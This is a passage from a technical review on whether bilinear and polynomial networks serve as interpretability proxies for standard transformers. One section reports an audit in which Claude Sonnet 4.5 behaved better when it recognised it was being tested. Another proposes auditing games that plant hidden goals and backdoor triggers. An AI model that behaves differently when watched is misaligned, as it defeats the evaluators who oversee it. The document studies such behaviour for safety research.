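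Olsson and colleagues then looked for induction heads in full transformers (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). They identified the heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, and found them in models with feed-forward layers and up to 13 billion parameters. They also asked whether these heads explain in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to predict later parts of a text better by using earlier parts. The heads formed during a short period early in training, just as in-context learning improved sharply. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that this change appears as a bump in the training loss curve.

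The causal evidence is strongest in small models. When Olsson and colleagues disabled induction heads in small attention-only models, in-context learning dropped sharply. They also changed the architecture so that one layer could form an induction head, and one-layer models then showed the same sudden improvement. For their largest models, they had only the coincidence in timing and similar behaviour. Another survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), accordingly calls it a hypothesis that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large transformers.

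So the evidence that induction heads also occur in large models is firm, but the evidence that they are important there is weaker. *Not All Attention Is Equal* goes further and credits Elhage and colleagues with finding that many circuits are universal across model sizes and training runs. That reading is generous, because their work concentrated on models with two layers or fewer.

According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the discovery also led to better state space models, which process text with a compact running memory instead of standard attention. Examples include H3 and BASED.

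This precedent only partly supports bilinear models. Elhage and colleagues simplified the transformer by removing parts of it but kept the same kind of attention heads as in full models, so Olsson and colleagues knew what to look for. A tensor transformer replaces both the attention and the feed-forward layers, so a researcher who finds a circuit in one can't expect to find the same arrangement of weights in a standard model. They could still look for the same behaviour, as Olsson and colleagues did with random tokens.

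A transformer with bilinear feed-forward layers and ordinary softmax attention would follow the precedent more closely. It would also include feed-forward layers, whose absence was the largest gap in the 2021 work. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues similarly suggest comparing individual paths through fully polynomial models, including paths through bilinear feed-forward layers. They hope this would reveal mechanisms beyond those of the two-layer attention-only models.

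Deep linear networks are an older example, which Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli analysed in 2013 to study how networks learn. A stack of linear layers can compute only a linear function, so it is useless as a proxy for what deep networks compute. But its learning is not linear, because the weights of different layers multiply one another. The smallest case has two weights, a and b, and should learn to multiply its input by s. If both weights start equal and training follows the gradient of half the squared error, their product p = ab changes at the rate

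dp/dt = 2p(s − p).

p grows slowly while it is small, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches s. Starting from p = 0.001, the network gets halfway to its target in 3.45 units of time if s = 1, but in only 1.90 if s = 2, so it learns stronger patterns first. A network with a single weight, starting from zero, gets halfway in 0.69 units for either value of s. Saxe and colleagues found that nonlinear networks also show long plateaus followed by sudden improvements.

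Both of these proxies kept the part of the network responsible for the phenomenon. By the same standard, bilinear models are promising for studying how layers combine pairs of features and how multiplication affects learning, but they are a poor choice for studying how neurons switch off or how softmax divides a fixed amount of attention among positions.

### A warning from image models

Studying a standard network does not guarantee reliable conclusions either. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that early work on standard networks misled the field about superposition. He and Chris Olah found the circuit first used to introduce the idea. The circuit, in the image model InceptionV1, seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now says they misread it, because no later neuron reads the car feature back out of that combination of neurons.

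He also retrained the network with ordinary improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. This raised the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret from almost none to 99–100%. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of its neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately.

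Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single job. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in the work during talks with Goodfire. If Cammarata is even partly right, modest changes to an architecture can greatly affect how readable its neurons are, so replacing SwiGLU could make them clearer or messier for reasons unrelated to the algebra. Researchers would also have less need of a proxy if they could read standard neurons directly.

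Better tools for standard models also weaken the case for a proxy. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a trained weight matrix as a product AB of two matrices whose entries are mostly zero. Each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so researchers can disable it and measure the effect on a task. For single matrices, the method matched trained alternatives such as transcoders, which are sparse substitutes for feed-forward layers, using less than 1% of their data. It usually needed fewer connections to reproduce a behaviour.

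Yan and colleagues applied the method to one matrix at a time in models with up to 27 billion parameters. In GPT-2 Small, they replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices at once, but then had to fine-tune the remaining values. The method simplifies only the linear steps and leaves the swish and softmax in place. One version can factorise the matrices without data, but finding a circuit still requires examples of the task.

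The main advantage of polynomial models is that analysis can cover their behaviour on every possible input, which neither of these approaches does. As testingthewaters recalls, Elhage and colleagues hoped that reverse engineering would help people anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had yet seen. Researchers who care most about rare behaviour therefore have a stronger reason to choose bilinear models than those who want to explain typical behaviour.

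### The dispute over reverse engineering

Even an ideal proxy model would be of limited use if reverse engineering were the wrong goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now starts from a safety problem and measures progress on a proxy task, which stands in for the real goal.

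Their leading example is an audit of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% on existing tests, partly because it recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations associated with this awareness. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They did this without reverse-engineering the model, and sparse autoencoders did not beat the simpler method.

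Nanda and colleagues are wary of toy models and even of GPT-2 Small, because researchers can easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise. They would accept such a project only with a convincing goal and a good proxy task. Their concern comes partly from their own work in 2024, when they spent much of their time on sparse autoencoders. They measured how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations, and later found that better scores were a poor guide to whether the autoencoders were useful. For instance, they had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to generalise better to unfamiliar data, but the classifiers mostly did not.

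Research on bilinear models could go wrong in the same way. Researchers can calculate many quantities exactly in these models, such as eigenvalues and similarity scores, and people tend to work on what they can calculate. A paper might show that five eigenvectors now describe a layer as well as ten did, yet bring no one closer to detecting a dangerous behaviour. However, Nanda and colleagues don't rule this research out. They usually recommend checking after about two weeks whether a direction is working, but allow more time for new architectures. They also say they would welcome a complicated method if it verifiably worked.

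Anthropic has since made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team changed partly because models' written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring, and partly because it has to investigate real incidents of misbehaviour. A small tensor transformer can't explain why a deployed Claude model did something, so bilinear models are a poor choice for anyone working to that schedule.

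Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) go further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that years of effort have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour because the field rests on a flawed assumption. A commenter on an essay by Leo Gao of OpenAI objects more specifically that the world is very detailed, and that a capable AI absorbs more of that detail than any person could hold in mind. The commenter adds that answering even one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model changes the answer.

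This objection also applies to polynomial architectures, since their coefficients contain as much detail as the network does. Error bounds like the one for a single bilinear layer help somewhat with the problem of hidden structure, but they don't yet cover a whole language model. If tensor transformers are easier to interpret, Riggs's failure to interpret even small ones is some evidence that the critics are right about larger models.

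Gao defends the older goal in that essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he says is his personal opinion. He compares full understanding to using a debugger, which lets programmers inspect a program as it runs instead of adding print statements and guessing from the output. He also expects future AI to differ a lot from current models, so he wants knowledge that will outlast them. Safety methods that work for unknown reasons may fail without warning.

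Gao thinks small models are a reasonable place to start. He thinks researchers could produce an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and would learn from studying it how to make an interpretable GPT-2. An architecture that can't reach the frontier could still be essential to that process. Gao is discussing sparse models, but the argument applies equally to bilinear ones.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao admits that existing methods are far from providing full understanding. Every current method scores exactly zero on the field's strictest measures, so researchers use weaker ones. Gao asks the field to value rigour more highly, since stricter tests make results look less impressive. Bilinear models could help because researchers could calculate how faithful some explanations are instead of estimating it from samples.

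*The pragmatic interpretability trap* defends ambitious research by criticising the alternative. It argues that once researchers have to compete with simple methods on a metric, the work that survives is whatever improved the metric, whether or not it produced any understanding. This is a fair warning, but it doesn't justify having no test, and so far few tests compare the usefulness of bilinear research with that of standard methods.

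Researchers already doing mathematical work on small networks are best placed to use bilinear models. The exact algebra directly serves their work, and they lose little by switching because they weren't going to help with next year's safety audits anyway. Researchers who study trained language models with activation-based tools gain less from switching, and should probably keep a small SwiGLU model as their main subject. The idea can get a fair trial without most of the field switching, because so few people work on it now that a handful more would greatly enlarge the group.

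An auditing game, which Nanda and colleagues recommend, would be a good trial. In this kind of task, one team trains a hidden goal into a model and another team, unaware of the goal, tries to discover it. Researchers could plant the same hidden behaviour in a small tensor transformer and in a SwiGLU model trained on the same text, then give separate teams equal time to find it by any method. They would need to repeat this with several behaviours, because one team might be luckier or more skilled. The most informative version would keep the trigger out of all the data the teams receive, since weight-based analysis should have its greatest advantage there. If the teams with tensor transformers still found the behaviour no more often than the other teams, it would be hard to argue that the algebra makes these models easier to understand in any way that matters for safety.

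## Do findings from bilinear models hold for standard networks?

Even if an auditing game showed that tensor transformers are easier to understand, findings from them might not apply to the standard networks that companies deploy. The best evidence so far comes from the mathematics of the layers, polynomial fits to a small image classifier, and networks trained on modular addition. It suggests that findings about typical behaviour often roughly apply to standard networks, but that this is much less safe to assume for findings about rare behaviour.

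### How close are the functions?

Take a single ReLU neuron whose input z follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The quadratic that comes closest to it on average is

0.20 + 0.50z + 0.20z².

When a ReLU neuron's input z follows a standard normal distribution, the best quadratic approximation explains about 97% of the variance in the neuron's output, compared with 73% for the best straight line. The fit is much worse far from zero. At z = −4, the quadratic gives 1.4 and ReLU gives 0. Inputs below −4 occur only about three times in 100,000, so they hardly affect the 97% figure.

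The 97% figure also depends on the neuron being active on half its inputs. A neuron that computes ReLU(z − t) with a higher threshold t is active less often, and a quadratic approximates it much less accurately.

| Threshold t | Inputs on which the neuron is active | Variance explained by the best line | Variance explained by the best quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 97% |
| 1 | 16% | 37% | 80% |
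| 2 | 2.3% | 9% | 35% |

Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in standard language models are sparse, so the lower rows are probably closer to practice than the top row.

For SwiGLU, let u and v be the values of one hidden entry on the two branches. Near zero,

swish(u) · v ≈ uv/2 + u²v/4.

The first term is half the bilinear product. The second term is cubic, so an interaction matrix cannot represent it. Further from zero, the sign of u matters most. The gate passes 2.86 at u = 3 but only −0.14 at u = −3, where a bilinear layer passes −3.

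If u and v are independent and standard normal, the best multiple of uv explains about 70% of the variance in the SwiGLU entry. The best quadratic, which also has a term in v alone, explains about 82%, and adding the cubic term raises this to more than 99%. A quadratic therefore fits SwiGLU less well than it fits a ReLU neuron that is active half the time, even though SwiGLU's formula looks more like a bilinear layer than ReLU's does.

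These figures measure how well one kind of layer can copy another when the weights feeding it stay fixed. Training might still lead both kinds of network to the same mechanism with different weights, so findings from bilinear models could hold for standard networks even if the copy is poor.

### Why small errors can grow

Suppose a researcher replaced every layer of a 12-layer network with a quadratic fit, and each fit kept 97% of the variance that reached it. About 69% of the original variance would remain at the end, or 38% in a 32-layer network. This calculation is crude because a transformer adds each layer's output to its input, which preserves more of the signal, but later layers might also depend heavily on the 3% that a fit discards.

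Unusual inputs cause a different problem, because polynomials grow fast. If −10 is fed into a chain of three ReLU neurons, each passing its output directly to the next, every neuron outputs 0. If the quadratic above replaces each ReLU, the outputs are about 15, 54 and 600. An error that starts outside the normal range can therefore get much larger at every step.

A fit can also be accurate on average and still miss a mechanism. A neuron that is active only on a backdoor's trigger contributes nothing to the variance on ordinary text, so a fit could omit it and still explain 100% of that variance.

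### A polynomial fit to a trained network

In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) measured how well polynomials fit a trained layer as a whole. Their method calculates the linear or quadratic function that best matches a standard layer after training, so it doesn't need a bilinear model. Rigg had also worked on bilinear layers with Pearce and colleagues.

"Closed form" means that a formula gives the coefficients directly, without training on examples. The formula assumes that the layer's inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with a known mean and covariance. Each neuron's input is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs plus a constant, so it is Gaussian too, and the averages that determine the fit reduce to integrals over one variable. A linear fit to a ReLU layer replaces each ReLU with a straight line whose slope is the probability that the neuron is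 active. A quadratic fit treats every product of two inputs as an extra input and solves the same kind of problem.

Belrose and Rigg chose Gaussian inputs because the Gaussian requires the fewest further assumptions of any distribution with a given mean and covariance. The fit should therefore reflect the network more than the quirks of a dataset. They also derived formulas for gated layers such as SwiGLU, but their experiments used only a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST.

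The exact quadratic calculation was too large even for MNIST. Its 784-pixel images give 307,720 distinct products of two pixels, and the covariance matrix of those products has almost 95 billion entries. Belrose and Rigg therefore calculated the coefficients as if pixels were independent and had equal variance, then adjusted them by gradient descent on artificial images. These images came from a mixture of Gaussians that matched the mean and covariance of each digit.

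On such images, the quadratic explained over 95% of the variance in the trained network's outputs. The linear and quadratic fits also changed differently during training:

- In the first few hundred steps, both fits improved, which suggests that the network was becoming simpler. This improvement disappeared when Belrose and Rigg compared predicted probabilities instead of raw outputs.
- Between 500 and 1,000 steps, the linear fit began to get sharply worse, and it continued to do so until about step 4,000. The quadratic fit hardly changed.

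Belrose and Rigg conclude that the network first learned mostly linear features and then mostly quadratic ones. The eigenvectors of the quadratic fit became readable and then less so. For the digit 3, they were easiest to recognise between about 4,000 and 16,000 training steps, before the network began to overfit.

Belrose and Rigg then used a fit to attack the original network. The linear fit's coefficients form a table with one row per pixel and one column per digit. From this table, they calculated the ten directions in pixel space that affect the outputs and ranked them by strength. Removing the four strongest directions from every test image pushed the ReLU network's accuracy below 50%, and removing all ten reduced it to chance, although people could still read the digits. The network's accuracy fell almost exactly in step with the accuracy of the fits.

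This is good evidence that the fit found directions the network relies on, including for images unlike those it trained on. But the attack used only the linear fit, which adds up each pixel's separate effect. It did not test whether the quadratic terms, which correspond to a bilinear layer's interaction matrix, correctly describe how the network combines pixels.

MNIST is also an unusually favourable dataset, since people find it hard to distinguish real digits from samples of a matching Gaussian mixture. Ordinary text is unlikely to resemble a Gaussian so closely. If it doesn't, Belrose and Rigg suggest starting from the Gaussian fit and adjusting it on samples from the real distribution, which makes the method more dependent on data.

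They list size as another limit. A quadratic fit to a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 34 billion coefficients when written out, and they consider polynomials above degree 2 infeasible for large models. If the best quadratic fits poorly, their method alone can do little.

If a single Gaussian describes the inputs, the best quadratic fit to a ReLU layer has a more compact form, which keeps all the trained weights and replaces each neuron's ReLU with a quadratic specific to that neuron. A bilinear layer with a constant added to its input can compute this exactly, because a square is a number multiplied by itself. The quadratic version takes hardly more memory to store than the original layer. Researchers could calculate it for each layer of a trained language model and measure its error. Belrose and Rigg left transformers to future work, but released software for the formulas,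 including those for gated layers.

### Modular addition

Modular addition allows a closer comparison because researchers have worked out in detail what both kinds of network learn. The task is to add a and b and give the remainder after dividing by p. A bilinear layer suits this task, as earlier sections described, so agreement between the two kinds of network is weaker evidence here than it would be on a task that depends on thresholds.

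*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) summarises a computation that several earlier papers had derived. The network represents a and b by cosines of a few frequencies, combines them into cosines and sines of the sum, and gives each candidate answer c the score

Σ cos(w(a + b − c)), with w = 2πk/p,

where the sum runs over the frequencies k. If c is the correct answer, every cosine is 1. For any other c they are smaller, and over several frequencies they tend to cancel out.

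Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that do this in a network whose neurons square their inputs. Each neuron adds cos(wa + φ₁) and cos(wb + φ₂), where φ₁ and φ₂ are offsets called phases, and squares the result. The square contains the product

2 cos(wa + φ₁) cos(wb + φ₂) = cos(w(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂) + cos(w(a − b) + φ₁ − φ₂).

Each neuron's output weights have the phase φ₁ + φ₂, so the part that depends on a + b adds up across neurons. The other parts have random phases and mostly cancel. Gromov found that ordinary training reached almost the same weights.

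*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) explains mathematically why such a solution is favoured. It proves that when a sufficiently wide squaring network separates right from wrong answers as clearly as possible for a given size of weights, each neuron uses a single frequency, and every possible frequency appears in at least one neuron. The single bilinear layer that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained also settled on particular frequencies.

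ReLU networks represent numbers in much the same way. In 2023, Nanda, Chan and colleagues found cosines of a few frequencies in a one-layer transformer with a ReLU feed-forward layer. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports the same kind of representation in a ReLU network, a network with the smoother GELU function and a transformer, each trained once. The networks reached the same solution whichever activation function they used, though at different speeds.

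The strongest evidence of agreement comes from *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026). He, Wang and colleagues trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons on every sum modulo 23, then replaced the ReLU with other functions without changing the weights.

| Function in place of ReLU | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| absolute value of x | 100% |
| x² | 100% |
| x⁴ | 100% |
| x | 4.1% |
| x³ | 3.6% |

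Weights trained in a ReLU network also work with perfect accuracy in a network that uses x² instead of ReLU, where guessing would give about 4%. The squaring network is a special case of a bilinear layer. He and colleagues explain the result by writing ReLU(x) as half of x plus half of its absolute value. The x part cancels across the neurons, leaving the absolute value, which is symmetric around zero, like x².

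### How the ReLU layer multiplies

The swap shows that the weights work with either function, but it doesn't show how the ReLU network performs what looks like a multiplication. Nanda, Chan and colleagues had described the numbers entering and leaving the feed-forward layer without explaining the step between. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains that step in a simplified transformer with p = 59, in which attention averages the two inputs.

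The layer receives cosines and sines of half the angle it needs. Write s for w(a + b)/2. A neuron with input phase φ computes ReLU(cos(s + φ)), up to a scaling factor, and its output weights have the phase 2φ. The phases of the neurons are spread around the circle, so adding up their outputs approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)).

Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. Replacing the ReLU with x² gives an integral with the same cosine, but its coefficient is π/2 instead of ⅔. With x or x³ the integral is zero, which is consistent with the failures in the table.

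A squaring neuron's output already contains the product, and the other neurons only have to cancel the remaining terms. With ReLU, the product appears only in the sum over many neurons, so Gromov's weights needed a wider network to reach perfect accuracy. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) later proved that a ReLU network with similar weights gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows.

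The explanation is also harder to verify for ReLU. When Yip and colleagues checked every input, the layer's output differed from the integral by 3 to 5%. From the weights alone, they could only guarantee an upper bound on the error of 48 to 70%, depending on the frequency. For a bilinear layer, a researcher can calculate the interaction between any two inputs exactly, so there is no gap between the measured error and the guaranteed bound.

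Some features of the ReLU network don't follow from the squaring version. The integral leaves a factor equal to the absolute value of cos(w(a − b)/2), so the signal at that frequency almost vanishes for some pairs of numbers. Yip and colleagues found that the network partly compensates, because about 84% of its neurons also carry a weaker component at twice their main frequency, which contributes to the correct answer when the main signal is weak. A formula with the cosine factor explained 86% of the variance in the outputs, while one without it explained 98%, because the extra components largely cancel the factor's effect.

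Someone who studied only squaring networks would probably have missed this correction. In the best squaring networks of Morwani and colleagues, each neuron has exactly one frequency, and the squaring networks they trained came very close to that. In their ReLU networks, the main frequency accounted for only about 90% of a typical neuron's input weights, measured by squared size. They trained the squaring and ReLU networks with different penalties on weight size, so the activation function may not explain the whole difference.

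A prediction can also be right about where an effect occurs but wrong about its size. He et al. showed that an idealised squaring network's output has peaks at two wrong answers, 2a and 2b, that are half as high as the peak at the correct answer. With ReLU, the same calculation gives peaks at the same two wrong answers, but they are only a third as high as the correct one.

Other differences do not come from the activation function. Most of the transformers that Yip and colleagues trained used three to five frequencies, while the theorem of Morwani and colleagues requires every frequency. ReLU does not explain this difference, because the ReLU network of He and colleagues used all 11 available frequencies. A fair comparison therefore has to change only one thing at a time.

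Findings about training carried over less well than findings about the final solution. He et al. report that squaring networks often trained unstably because a few neurons with favorable initial phases grew much faster than the rest, while ReLU networks consistently reached the desired solution.

The modular addition results support transferring a broad description, such as "the network adds angles at several frequencies", but not an account of what each neuron does. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) illustrates how much bilinear and ReLU neurons can differ. It approximates z² with eight ReLU units, with an error of at most 1/49 for z between −1 and 1. Since a product can be written as the difference of two squares, copying a single bilinear entry this way takes 16 ReLU units, and the copy fails outside the chosen range.

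### Differences that researchers should expect

Some differences between bilinear and standard networks follow from their formulas, so researchers can allow for them in advance.

Bilinear heads have denser attention patterns than softmax heads, and their negative weights also let them ignore two positions by making the contributions cancel. A softmax head would have to give both positions almost no weight. A cancelling head in a tensor transformer therefore probably has no exact counterpart in a standard model, so researchers would have to look for the same behaviour in standard models instead, as they did with induction heads.

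Bilinear layers and the SwiGLU layers in current language models can both store two opposite features along one direction, so findings about such features should transfer better to current models from bilinear models than from GPT-2.

But a bilinear entry's output also stays the same if u and v both change sign, which is not true of SwiGLU. So an eigenvector from a bilinear layer may respond to both a pattern and its exact opposite, while a SwiGLU model may have learned only one of them. A bilinear model can avoid unwanted responses by using the constant in its input or by cancelling them elsewhere, but the researcher has to check whether it has done so.

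Bilinear and SwiGLU layers have no global bound on sensitivity, whereas a ReLU layer does. Raising u by 1 changes a bilinear entry by v, however large v is. The same is roughly true in SwiGLU when u is well above zero, but when u is well below zero, the entry barely changes. Researchers can therefore use a bilinear model to study how gated layers amplify small changes, but its numbers apply to SwiGLU only where u is well above zero.

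These differences affect some kinds of finding more than others:

| Finding in a bilinear model | Likely to hold with SwiGLU? |
|---|---|
| Which features the layer combines | often, if both models learn the same features |
| Opposite features share a direction | yes, as a general possibility |
| The joint effect of two features doesn't depend on the others | only approximately, and not when the gate closes |
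| A particular neuron has a particular role | no reason to expect it |
| No other input triggers the behaviour | no, this needs separate proof |

The judgements in the table are inferences from the formulas and the small experiments above. The last row matters most for safety, because a bound that holds for every input to a bilinear layer depends on that layer's weights. A standard model has different weights and computes a different function, so it can violate the bound.

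### Expanding a standard network term by term

Researchers could avoid the question of whether findings transfer by turning the standard network itself into a polynomial. Redwood Research took this approach in 2022 when it tried to split standard networks into terms, but it never published the experiments. Shlegeris and Greenblatt mention the work briefly in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*.

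Even for a single ReLU layer, the number of terms in a polynomial approximation quickly becomes a problem. With 768 inputs, going from degree 2 to degree 4 adds about 15 billion terms for each output. For a ReLU neuron that is active half the time, this raises the explained variance from 97% to just under 99%. Higher degrees improve the fit even more slowly, and no finite number of terms reproduces the ReLU exactly. Stacking two degree-4 layers gives a polynomial of degree 16.

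A polynomial network's expansion has just as many terms for its degree, but it stops at a known degree and has no approximation error. Methods such as tensor similarity can then compute some of the network's properties without writing out the terms. Researchers could apply these methods to a stack of quadratic fits to a standard network, but the results would describe the fits, not the network itself. They would have to show separately that the errors stayed small throughout the network.

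### Testing transfer with matched pairs

A direct test would use pairs of language models trained on the same text, with the same size and training settings. One model would have bilinear feed-forward layers and the other SwiGLU. Both should keep softmax attention at first, so that researchers know what to blame if a finding doesn't transfer. The test would then go as follows:

1. Find a mechanism in the bilinear model's weights, and write down what it predicts before looking inside the standard model.
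2. Find the same features in the standard model by what they respond to, since there is no reason to expect matching neurons.
3. Switch those features on and off in the standard model, or change their strength, and compare the effects with the prediction.
4. Repeat this for many mechanisms and several training runs.

The negation circuit that Pearce and colleagues found in a bilinear model would be a good first case. Its weights suggest that a negation feature and a negative-sentiment feature act together, with little effect from either alone. To test this in the SwiGLU model, a researcher would measure the circuit's output with both features on, with each one on alone, and with both off. The joint effect is

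(both on) − (negation only) − (sentiment only) + (both off).

In the bilinear layer, the joint effect of the two features doubles if either becomes twice as strong, and other features don't change it. The SwiGLU model could match this prediction completely, have a joint effect in the same direction that levels off or depends on context, or have no joint effect. Recording these outcomes separately would be more informative than recording only whether the mechanism transferred, because a researcher using a bilinear model as a proxy needs to know which parts of the description to trust.

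The features must come from the model, not from the researcher's expectations. If the researcher trains a separate sparse autoencoder on each model, a failure could mean that one autoencoder missed the feature. This is a serious risk, since Pearce and colleagues found that the apparent simplicity of a bilinear layer depended heavily on how long they trained the autoencoder. Using several methods to find the features would reduce this risk.

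The experiment's success rate also needs to be compared with other results. Researchers should test the same predictions on a second bilinear model trained from different random weights. If a mechanism doesn't recur there, it probably arose by chance in one training run, and its absence from the SwiGLU model would be weak evidence about the architecture. They should also test predictions with the features deliberately mismatched, to see how often a false mechanism passes. Finally, they should test predictions from one small SwiGLU model on another. If those succeeded much more often than predictions from the bilinear model, researchers studying standard models would have little reason to start with a bilinear one.

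Nobody appears to have run this test on language models. Pearce and colleagues compared the losses of the original and fine-tuned TinyLlama but not their mechanisms. Gao and colleagues made edits in one model and tested them in another, but their sparse model was trained to match its dense partner. Matched pairs would have no such training, so agreement between them would be better evidence that both architectures learn the same thing independently.

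Some of the necessary models already exist. Pearce and colleagues trained bilinear and SwiGLU models with about 30 million parameters on the same children's stories. Riggs has published models of about 500 million parameters, including a bilinear and a SwiGLU version, both with softmax attention. Researchers could start with the small pair and a few dozen mechanisms. They would need more training runs to separate the effect of the architecture from chance, but training models this small would take little effort compared with finding and testing the mechanisms.
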